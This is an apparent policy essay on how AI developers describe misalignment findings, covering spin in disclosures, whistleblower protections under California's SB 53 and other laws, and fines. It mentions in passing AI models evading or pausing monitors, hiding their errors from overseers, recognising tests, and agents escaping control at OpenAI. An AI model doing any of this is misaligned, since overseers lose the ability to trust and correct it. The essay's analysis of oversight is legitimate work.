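Adding disclosure requirements has mostly made disclosures longer. Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence showed in 2017 that the typical annual report roughly doubled in length between 1996 and 2013, with more boilerplate and less specific detail. New disclosure rules accounted for most of the growth. Lawyers have good reason to reuse wording that has never led to a lawsuit, and AI developers' lawyers will soon have a stock of it.

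The closest financial parallel to AI incident reporting is the SEC's 2023 rule on cyberattacks. A company must disclose a material incident, meaning one important to a reasonable investor, within four business days of deciding that it is material. It must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The company discloses the incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which is reserved for material cyber incidents.

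In the first months, several companies filed under that heading while stating that the incident wasn't material, or that they hadn't decided yet. They were probably being cautious, but investors could no longer tell from the heading which incidents were serious. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, director of the SEC's corporate finance division, encouraged companies to report such incidents under Item 8.01, a general heading for voluntary news, and many did. This made the first heading more informative. It also gave companies an accepted way to announce a breach early while calling it minor, and they choose the heading based on their own judgement of materiality.

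California's deception category requires a similar but harder judgement about catastrophic risk. A company that has lost customer records can estimate what the loss will cost, but there is no comparable way to estimate how much a disabled monitor raises the risk of a disaster. SEC filings are also public, so investors can challenge a company's choice of heading, whereas California keeps its incident reports confidential.

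A company's wording can mislead even where its duty to disclose is clear. In October 2024 the SEC charged four technology companies over how they had described earlier intrusions. The agency said one of them, Unisys, had presented cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew hackers had already broken in twice and taken data. An AI developer would be making the same kind of statement if it wrote "Our models could in future evade oversight" when one of them had already done so.

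### Crash reports and restaurant grades

A standard form takes some of these choices away. Since June 2021, the US road safety regulator's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was running within 30 seconds of the impact. The form has fixed fields for details such as the date, the road, the injuries and the vehicle's speed. It also has a space for a narrative, which companies may ask the regulator to withhold as confidential business information.

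Waymo's crash narratives are generally public, while Tesla had withheld nearly all of its own in the data released through 2025. Anyone could count Tesla's crashes from the fixed fields, but only the regulator could read the company's free-text accounts of what had happened.

Crash counts can mislead too. The regulator warns against using them to rank companies, since the reports don't include the number of miles driven. A carmaker whose vehicles automatically transmit crash data will also learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so it will look more dangerous. An AI developer with thorough monitoring would have the same problem under a rule that published only the number of incidents.

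Restaurant hygiene is the standard example of a simple format that changed behaviour. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a grade card to display in the window after each inspection. Restaurants had been inspected for years, but customers hadn't seen the results. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, matched inspection records with tax data on restaurants' revenue and with hospital admissions across California. They found that inspection scores rose by about 5% and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Restaurants with an A earned 5% more than those with a B, although revenue hadn't depended on hygiene before the cards.

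Lenient inspectors could have produced the higher scores, so the figure on illness mattered most, but it has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the analysis with more hospital data and with records of illnesses that doctors must report. It found the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California in the years before the cards were introduced, and illness then dropped sharply across the region.

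Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion, but reported that the decline in Los Angeles was clear only in comparison with central and northern California, and was statistically insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. It's therefore doubtful that the cards prevented much illness. The separate finding on revenue suggests that customers will use information if it's simple and they see it at the right moment. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, supports this. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, and a prominent alert reduced it by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to earn another.

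Restaurants had little room for spin because an inspector set the grade and the county designed the card that displayed it. Under SB 53, AI developers assess their own models, choose the scale for rating them and write the public report.

### Advisers who exaggerated more

Disclosure can also make people less careful. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had some people advise others on the value of coins in a jar. The advisers got a better look at the jar, but some of them earned more when the other person guessed too high. When these advisers had to disclose this conflict of interest, they exaggerated more than when they did not. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration.

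Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure can make matters worse. An adviser who has admitted to a bias may feel morally licensed to act on it, since the other person has had fair warning. Advisers may also exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount their advice. They examined both mechanisms in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They too concluded that mandatory disclosure can do harm, and added that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

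Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that some experiments from other laboratories suggest that feedback, sanctions and social norms soften the perverse effect. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own finding, but the point is fair, because readers can correct for a bias only if they know roughly how large it is.

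The experiments apply only loosely to AI developers. Everyone already knows that a developer profits from its model, so requiring it to say so would change little. Transparency laws instead require it to disclose evidence, and teams with lawyers write the documents. Still, the idea of a moral licence suggests that a company that has put an awkward result in its system card may feel freer to leave it out of the launch post, reasoning that anyone could have looked it up.

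### What carries over to AI

Spin was least common where someone other than the discloser had set the measure or held the full results, and it persisted most in free text. The table compares the main features of the older rules with their nearest equivalents for AI.

| Feature | What happened elsewhere | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Measure named before the result** | Fewer trials reported success, but roughly a third still changed their measure | Tests and thresholds in a developer's framework |
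| **Regulator has the data and publishes its reading** | Drug companies rarely contradicted it after 2007 | EU Model Report, though the AI Office keeps it confidential |
| **Standard format, filled in by an inspector** | Customers responded; effect on health disputed | None in the state laws |
| **Readers who can judge the bias** | Discounted too little unless the bias was obvious | Officials and researchers more than customers |
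| **Summary in the discloser's own words** | Spin in over half of abstracts on failed trials; more boilerplate in company filings | SB 53's summaries of results |
| **Duty that depends on materiality** | Companies chose the heading for a cyberattack | California's deception category |

The measures in the first two rows are the most promising, and an AI law could copy them fairly easily. A developer could file its test plan with a public register before testing a model, and the register could keep every version. The AI Office could publish a short verdict on each Model Report, even if the report stayed secret. Researchers could then do for system cards what Phillips and colleagues did for drug trials.

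But these features worked in medicine because people already agreed on what to measure. Every hospital counts deaths the same way, and researchers share a convention for when a difference is too large to be chance. Boutron and colleagues could identify spin because they knew which trials had failed. No such agreement exists for misalignment. In the invented case of the paused monitor, one company might report 12 incidents in 400 tasks, a second might count only the three with edited logs, and a third might decide that the model had simply found a faster way to work. A critic who called any of these reports spin would have no accepted standard to cite.

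Registering a bad measure wouldn't help much, since a developer could honestly report that its model had passed an easy test. Experienced cardiologists would notice a trial that measured something trivial, but AI evaluators still disagree about which tests are trivial. A fixed test might also stop working, because a developer can train a model to pass it and a model may recognise the test and behave better during it.

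There are also far fewer cases to study in AI, because only a handful of companies build the largest models, whereas researchers compared hundreds of drug trials before and after a change in the law. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug if a company withholds its results, but none of the American AI laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. And medical researchers have mostly looked for spin that makes a treatment seem better, so we can learn little from their work about developers who make a finding sound more dramatic than it was.

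Drug trials may even be the wrong part of medicine to compare. Most of the evidence of improvement concerns whether a drug works, which companies set out to measure. A misalignment finding is more like a side effect, an unplanned result that turns up in the records of patients who took part for another reason. Turner and colleagues didn't study whether reporting of side effects had improved. In earlier work on older antidepressants, they found that published accounts of serious harms were often incomplete and didn't match what the companies had told the FDA.

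## Whether employees can contradict the official account

Medical researchers could catch misreported drug trials because the FDA held the full results. No American agency holds the equivalent for AI models, so the employees who ran the tests or read the logs are the people most likely to notice a misleading account.

Employees who know about a finding can affect what a company publishes even if they never speak, because the company has to consider that they might. Suppose ten employees know that a summary leaves out the worst result, and each has a 5% chance of telling the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If only three know, it's about 14%. Colleagues influence each other, so the real figures would differ, but a company can clearly make a misleading account less likely to be exposed by limiting who sees the results.

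It can also make speaking riskier for employees who do see them. An employee needs a way to pass on what they know without losing their job, and a recipient who can act on it. Whistleblower laws address both needs.

### Covered employees under SB 53

SB 53 gives its widest protection to covered employees, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a broad reading of that definition could include a large share of a developer's staff, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. A security engineer has a good claim to be covered, because this part of the law, unlike the rules on incident reports, counts a theft of model weights that damages property as a critical safety incident.

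Covered employees must have "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules. They don't have to be right, and they don't have to wait until somebody is hurt, although the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, reported in December 2025 that they must wait. Most kinds of critical safety incident do require harm, but that definition only determines who counts as a covered employee, not what they may report.

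The danger has to be enormous. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths falls short, and that several smaller accidents with the same cause might not count as the required "single incident". An employee who had warned in June 2026 that OpenAI's test environment was insecure would have had to argue that this could lead to a catastrophe, though it actually led to a break-in with limited damage.

The law protects disclosures to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, outside evaluators or the public. The California Legislature didn't define "federal authority", and the term may not cover even a member of Congress.

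Large developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must send anyone who files a report a monthly update on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those whom the report accuses. These briefings could do more to prevent spin than anything else in this part of the law, because directors who have read an engineer's objection will find it harder to defend a misleading statement as an honest mistake.

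An employee may use the channel on a good-faith belief, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a higher standard. So an employee could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under this part of the law. LawAI adds that the company may be able to work out who wrote a report, especially if few people can use the channel, and that the law doesn't expressly forbid it from trying. The law also doesn't stop a company from having its own lawyers run the process.

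### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely admit that they dismissed somebody for complaining, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. Under SB 53, an employee must show that a protected disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. An employee can also ask for a temporary court order before trial. The judge must consider whether refusing it would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal doesn't suspend the order.

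These rules help only if the law protects the kind of complaint the employee made. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Based on that description, SB 53's burden of proof would probably not have helped her, because the law's list of catastrophic risks doesn't include harm to children from a consumer product.

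The penalties are also light. LawAI notes that California's labour commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a large developer. A lawsuit is a more serious threat because an employee who wins can recover legal fees as well as damages. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the statute doesn't specify back pay or compensation and will invite litigation over what employees can claim. Under SB 53, however, the law's remedies are in addition to those available under other state laws.

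### What other staff can report

Employees outside the safety team can rely on section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which applies to every industry. It protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to correct it. Before 2026 it was of little use against misleading claims, since a misleading system card usually broke no law written for AI. SB 53 now forbids certain misleading statements, so an accountant or a data engineer can report one to the attorney general and be protected against retaliation. LawAI says this lets employees correct companies' statements about their safety frameworks for the first time, though only to officials.

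These employees get no such protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, however serious it is. Neither law protects contractors, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but outside evaluation firms can't make that argument.

### The amendments of September 2025

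According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts of SB 53 also protected contractors, board members and corporate officers, but amendments made between September 2 and September 5, 2025, limited the new protections to covered employees. The governor's expert group had recommended that a law also cover contractors and third parties.

The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the change "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, another early supporter of the bill, said an employee would now need "a crystal ball" to show that a problem would cause so much damage. That overstates the burden, since the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe it would. But an employee who depends on their salary may well read the statute as cautiously as she did.

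Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the newspaper that protecting too many people would lead more of them to use the law unfairly, and that the sponsors took companies' worries about trade secrets and bad publicity seriously. But the law protects disclosures to officials and people inside the company, not to reporters, so covering contractors would have put few secrets at risk.

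Senator Scott Wiener called the law "a very bold new step" because it protects people who report dangerous practices that may be legal. That is a fair description compared with California's general labour law, but the Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways already protect such people and also cover contractors. When asked about the late changes, Wiener said he couldn't recall the details.

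The amendments weakened protection less for employees who report spin. An earlier version, described in a California Legislature analysis, expressly protected employees who reported "false or misleading statements" about a developer's management of critical risk. The final law has nearly the same effect, because such a statement violates SB 53 and any employee may report a violation. The main difference is that the final law exempts statements made in good faith, and an employee may not know why a colleague chose a particular phrase.

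### Other states, Congress and Europe

New York's RAISE Act has no matching provisions. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier* lists whistleblower protection among the differences that remained after legislators rewrote the act in March 2026. But New York's general labour law is broader than SB 53 in some ways. It protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. They usually have to try to notify their employer before going to a public body. Illinois has had a similar danger standard in its general Whistleblower Act since January 2025. Neither law will help many of the people who build frontier models, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco and their staff there would normally depend on California law.

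| | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom outside the company | Going public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Covered employees | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities | No protection |
| **California, general law** | All employees | Violations of any law | Government and law enforcement agencies | No protection |
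| **New York, general law** | Employees, former employees, contractors | Violations; substantial and specific public danger | Public bodies | No protection |
| **Illinois, general law** | Employees | Violations; substantial and specific public danger | Government and law enforcement agencies | No protection |
| **European Union** | Workers, contractors, board members, job applicants, and relatives or colleagues at risk | Breaches of the AI Act | National authorities, AI Office | Protection in limited circumstances |

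The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. To be protected, whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. If they report to the authorities and nobody takes appropriate action, usually within three months, they may go to the press and keep their protection. They may go to the press immediately if they reasonably believe the public faces imminent danger. The directive also counts conduct that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules as a breach, which could cover a summary that is literally true but misleading.

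Since November 2025 the AI Office has run an encrypted channel through which people can report breaches anonymously. The Code of Practice commits its signatories to a healthy risk culture, and one sign it lists is that they don't retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. This commitment covers information about risks, so it can apply even where no rule has been broken. But the directive works through the laws of member states, and a researcher employed in San Francisco would struggle to use a French or Irish court against an American employer.

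Congress has been considering broader whistleblower protections. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections. None of the three had become law when Sayidali and colleagues compared them on August 20, 2026. They consider Grassley's bill the strongest. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. The proposals would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration, a practice SB 53 allows.

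### An engineer who objects to a true summary

In an earlier example, a company's model hid its own errors from its overseers in three of 200 runs, and the company reported that the model's accounts were "accurate 98.5% of the time". The engineer who found the three cases might think this description will mislead readers.

If testing the model is part of the employee's job, she is probably a covered employee. If she only restored the damaged tables, she may not be, but the general labour law still lets her report a violation. Either way, she needs reasonable cause to believe that the sentence is materially misleading, that it concerns catastrophic risk, and that the good-faith exemption doesn't excuse it. Under the company's framework, the test counts as one for catastrophic risk, which helps her case. A message in which a manager asked for wording that "won't scare anyone" would help more.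 Without one, her complaint may only be a disagreement with her colleagues about emphasis, and a lawyer might tell her that her protection is uncertain.

A California employee who thinks her company's published account of a misalignment finding leaves something out can tell her manager, use the company's anonymous reporting channel or write to the state attorney general. The state's whistleblower provisions don't protect her if she posts the missing information online or sends the relevant logs to an outside evaluator.

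Even if the engineer does everything correctly, the public may learn nothing. Her report to the attorney general is exempt from public records requests, as a company's incident report is. The attorney general may pass it to the Legislature, the governor or federal agencies, and from January 2027 must publish a yearly summary of such reports with identifying details removed. The state has so few large developers that a summary vague enough to hide her identity may also hide which system card she complained about. She can make the misleading sentence riskier for the company, but she can't correct it for readers unless the company or the attorney general acts.

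An employee who thinks the company has exaggerated a finding can use the same route. Such complaints are probably rarer, since people tend to be more willing to risk their careers to report a danger than to correct an exaggeration.

### Resigning and speaking publicly

Two employees took the unprotected route of going public in autumn 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on September 8 that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press (*'Gambling with our lives'*, Fortune, 2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3 (*OpenAI safety leader who led 12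 launch reports quits*, The News International, 2026). He later said that OpenAI's culture was broken (*Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, Simon, 2026).

Employees who have already left can't be fired, but they still face contractual and financial risks. Coxon gave up shares that would have vested two months later, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from going to the authorities or their superiors, but it doesn't generally ban promises not to criticise an employer in public.

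Coxon and Robinson both contradicted their employers' accounts of how careful they were. Anthropic had said that it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", but Coxon said that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other. Robinson argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures", according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

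As reported, neither man based his case on a specific misalignment finding that his company had misdescribed. Readers learned that informed people were alarmed, which is useful, but they couldn't use that to check a system card. Robinson would have been an unusually good witness on how OpenAI words its safety reports, but his public criticism was mainly about pace and culture. Departing employees also choose what to stress. Coxon gave up his shares, which is decent evidence that he was sincere, and he denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, but his forecasts could still be wrong.

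Some Anthropic employees have criticised the company without leaving. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. He was relying on his employer's tolerance, since no California whistleblower provision clearly protects a public post.

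### The dismissals at OpenAI

At about the time Robinson resigned, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing sensitive information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

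Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to guard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups, and that the law "probably shouldn't". His view has some merit, since an evaluator has no legal power to make a company change anything, and a leaked description of the company's systems could help somebody steal a model.

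But outside investigators depend on employees to explain what they are reading. The three researchers wrote that the company's handling of their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They are not neutral, but employees can become more careful without knowing who was right. If employees start clearing every message to an evaluator with a lawyer, outside reports will contain less information that the company didn't choose to show.

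### What corporate fraud shows about protection and rewards

Economists have better data on employees who expose corporate fraud. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that the companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed about 17%, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, the employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities as a result.

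Legal protection by itself seemed to change little. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies new protection against retaliation, but the share of frauds they exposed didn't rise afterwards. Financial rewards appeared to matter more. In healthcare, where employees can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, they exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

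Later research supports rewards more directly. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, people whose tips lead to penalties of more than $1 million are entitled to between 10% and 30% of the money. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared companies that were newly exposed to such rewards with companies whose employees already had similar incentives under state law. They estimated that the act reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%. Protection may also work if it covers what employees stand to lose. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that employees made more workplace safety complaints when their state raised unemployment benefits, which made losing a job less costly.

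Some evidence supports internal channels too. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies. Companies whose staff used these channels more had fewer lawsuits later and paid about 20% less in settlements. This doesn't prove that the channels prevented anything, because employees may be more willing to trust hotlines at well-run companies.

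All of this research is limited because nobody can count the frauds that stayed hidden. In a later paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. They based the estimate on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which brought unusual scrutiny to its former clients. The proportion could be lower for misleading accounts of misalignment, since fraud usually leaves false figures in the books, whereas a slanted summary may contain none.

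SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. Even if it matched Dodd-Frank's reward of 10% to 30% of the penalty, a whistleblower would get at most $300,000 per violation, because SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. That is far less than the nearly $2 million in shares Kokotajlo had at stake. Employees of publicly traded developers such as Google and Meta could potentially earn more by reporting a misleading safety claim to the Securities and Exchange Commission if it also deceived investors, because penalties there can be far larger.

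## Who checks the reports and what a misleading one costs

An employee can warn officials that a report is misleading, but to act on the warning, the officials need evidence, legal authority and a penalty large enough to matter to the company. The new laws divide these among different agencies and keep the public from seeing most of what the agencies receive.

### Who sees what

| | Who receives the private reports | What the public gets |
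|---|---|---|
| **California** | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly totals on incidents, from January 2027 |
| **New York** | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly totals on incidents, from January 2028 |
| **Illinois** | Emergency management agency and attorney general | High-level summary of each yearly audit, once audits begin in 2028 |
| **European Union** | AI Office | Summary of the Model Report, where publication is needed to reduce risk |

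California's Office of Emergency Services receives both incident reports and large developers' summaries of the risks of using their models internally. The statute, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, exempts both from public records requests. The office must review every incident report from developers and restrict access to the summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office may decide not to review those reports.

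The yearly totals cover only incidents, so nothing from the internal-use summaries will reach the public through them, even as a number. Readers also won't be able to tell from a line such as "three incidents, two involving internal use" which developer was responsible, or whether a developer with no incidents had looked for any.

New York's office will receive the same two kinds of report. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it can also add reporting or publication requirements. The office could require every summary of a misalignment test to give the number of trials and failures, so a developer could no longer write only that its results were "within the limits". The law firm Davis Polk notes that the office would first have to invite public comment, so developers could object.

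The European Model Report goes to the AI Office, and the public may see very little of it. A public summary is not always required, and when it is, it can be very general.

### Candour in private and spin in public

Confidentiality should make developers more willing to tell officials about problems. In the earlier example of strategic ignorance, the company would test again once the cost of reporting a bad result fell from $8 million to below $5 million. A confidential report could cut the cost that far by avoiding lost sales and perhaps delaying lawsuits. It also lets a company explain how it caught a model evading a monitor without teaching others how to evade that monitor.

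Aviation offers some support for this. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and other aviation staff report mistakes and near misses to an agency that can't punish them. But NASA publishes many of the accounts after removing names, which is possible because thousands of people file reports each year. There are about five large AI developers, so a detailed account would often identify the company.

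The argument against confidentiality is that a company can give officials and customers different accounts, as in the case of the paused monitors. Only an official could notice the contradiction, and the official who reads the private report may not be the one who can sue.

In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties, including for misleading claims about catastrophic risk. The statute lets the Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to other parts of government, but that provision doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. Prosecutors might be able to see the summaries as staff with a need to know. Otherwise, they might have to demand them from the company, and they would need to suspect something first. New York's office may share both incident reports and summaries with the state's attorney general. However, Davis Polk points out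 that the New York law has no enforcement provision for its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek penalties for a misleading statement only if it is about whether a developer follows its own framework.

OpenAI's case in California shows how much a developer's public disclosures can differ from what it tells officials. According to the state, OpenAI told the attorney general's office during an investigation that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times in testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. The state alleges that OpenAI still withheld the details, and the public learned the number only because the state sued.

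The figure of 80 is hard to interpret because "lost control" could cover anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to an attack on another company. California's first yearly totals would not have to include any of the 80 if they all fell outside the definition of a critical safety incident. The state's emergency office said the Hugging Face breach fell outside it.

Confidential filing therefore seems most useful for early, uncertain findings that a company might otherwise avoid making. It is harder to justify once the company has fixed the problem and is making public claims about the same model. A law could require companies to publish their private summaries after a year, with security details removed. This would keep much of the incentive to be candid and eventually let outsiders compare the summaries with the companies' public accounts.

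### What the fines deter

SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), they can reach $1 million per violation, and violations include false and misleading statements. New York allows penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act. It can also charge a large developer $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement.

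Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose this fine for breaches of the Act's duties and for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information. A misleading blog post is not in itself grounds for a fine, so the penalties deter misleading statements to regulators more than misleading statements to the public.

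A company deciding whether to slant a report will also consider its chance of being caught. If that chance is 10% and the fine is $1 million, the expected fine is $100,000. The table compares several rules, assuming that a company commits one violation, pays the maximum fine if caught, and gains $8 million by avoiding an honest report. The European row also assumes a turnover of $20 billion.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 10% chance | Chance of being caught needed to outweigh the gain |
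|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | $1 million | $100,000 | Not possible |
| **New York, later violation** | $3 million | $300,000 | Not possible |
| **California, before amendments** | $10 million | $1 million | 80% |
| **New York, original act, later violation** | $30 million | $3 million | 27% |
| **European Union** | $600 million | $60 million | 1.3% |

Even if detection were certain, the present American fines wouldn't exceed the gain from a misleading report. California could fine a developer $8 million by counting eight violations, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether a misleading system card is one violation or one for each misleading sentence. If the chance of being caught were 10%, the state would have to count 80 violations for the expected fine to reach $8 million.

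The European figure also overstates the threat, because regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. If the Commission typically fined companies a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine would be $6 million, slightly less than the gain. The 10% chance is also only an assumption. It is probably higher when the contradictory evidence is in the company's own published documents, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, and much lower when the evidence exists only in internal logs.

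### Reputation and older laws

Being caught can cost a company far more than a fine if customers stop trusting it. At a 10% chance of exposure, the loss of trust would have to cost more than $80 million to outweigh the same $8 million gain. A loss that large is plausible for a company with billions in revenue, but honest reports of bad news also damage its reputation. Concern for reputation therefore discourages spin only if customers punish a company much more for misleading them than for having the problem. A business customer that mainly wants a model to write good code may not care much about either.

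Securities law can make a misleading safety claim expensive if investors relied on it. It bans materially misleading statements in connection with buying or selling shares, and investors can sue for their losses. SB 53 gives private parties no right to sue, as the National Law Review notes. Investors suing under securities law must show, however, that the information was important to them and usually that the share price fell when the truth came out. News that a model hid three errors in a test might not move the price. Government fines under securities law can be modest too. Unisys, which had described known hacks as a hypothetical risk, paid $4 million to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

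Consumer law has led to more direct action. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's deceptive practices law and other laws, seeking up to $10,000 per violation. California's case is much closer to a dispute about misalignment because it concerns models that escaped their developer's control, while Florida's concerns harm from ChatGPT.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach and had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena by the end of September, according to his office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models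 under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

In its complaint, the state objects that OpenAI's statements and press coverage evoked "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI, when the attack was a foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. A dramatic account of what a model did can make its developer look less responsible, because readers focus on the model and forget that the developer removed its safeguards.

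These are allegations in a complaint written to persuade. For instance, the state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI wrote in its published account that its own staff traced the attack after an internal alert. OpenAI replied to the suit that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and told the affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also said the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

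The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that other statutes forbid. But the state's most serious action over an AI incident rests mainly on laws that long predate frontier AI. Investigators used subpoenas to get information they hadn't received under the new reporting requirements.

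The older law may also carry the larger penalty. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 losses of control, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 in total. If it counted one for each customer who saw a misleading assurance, the total could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. A court may well decide that assurances on a technical web page are different from sales brochures, but the possibility of a per-customer count gives OpenAI a much stronger reason to settle than SB 53's cap does.

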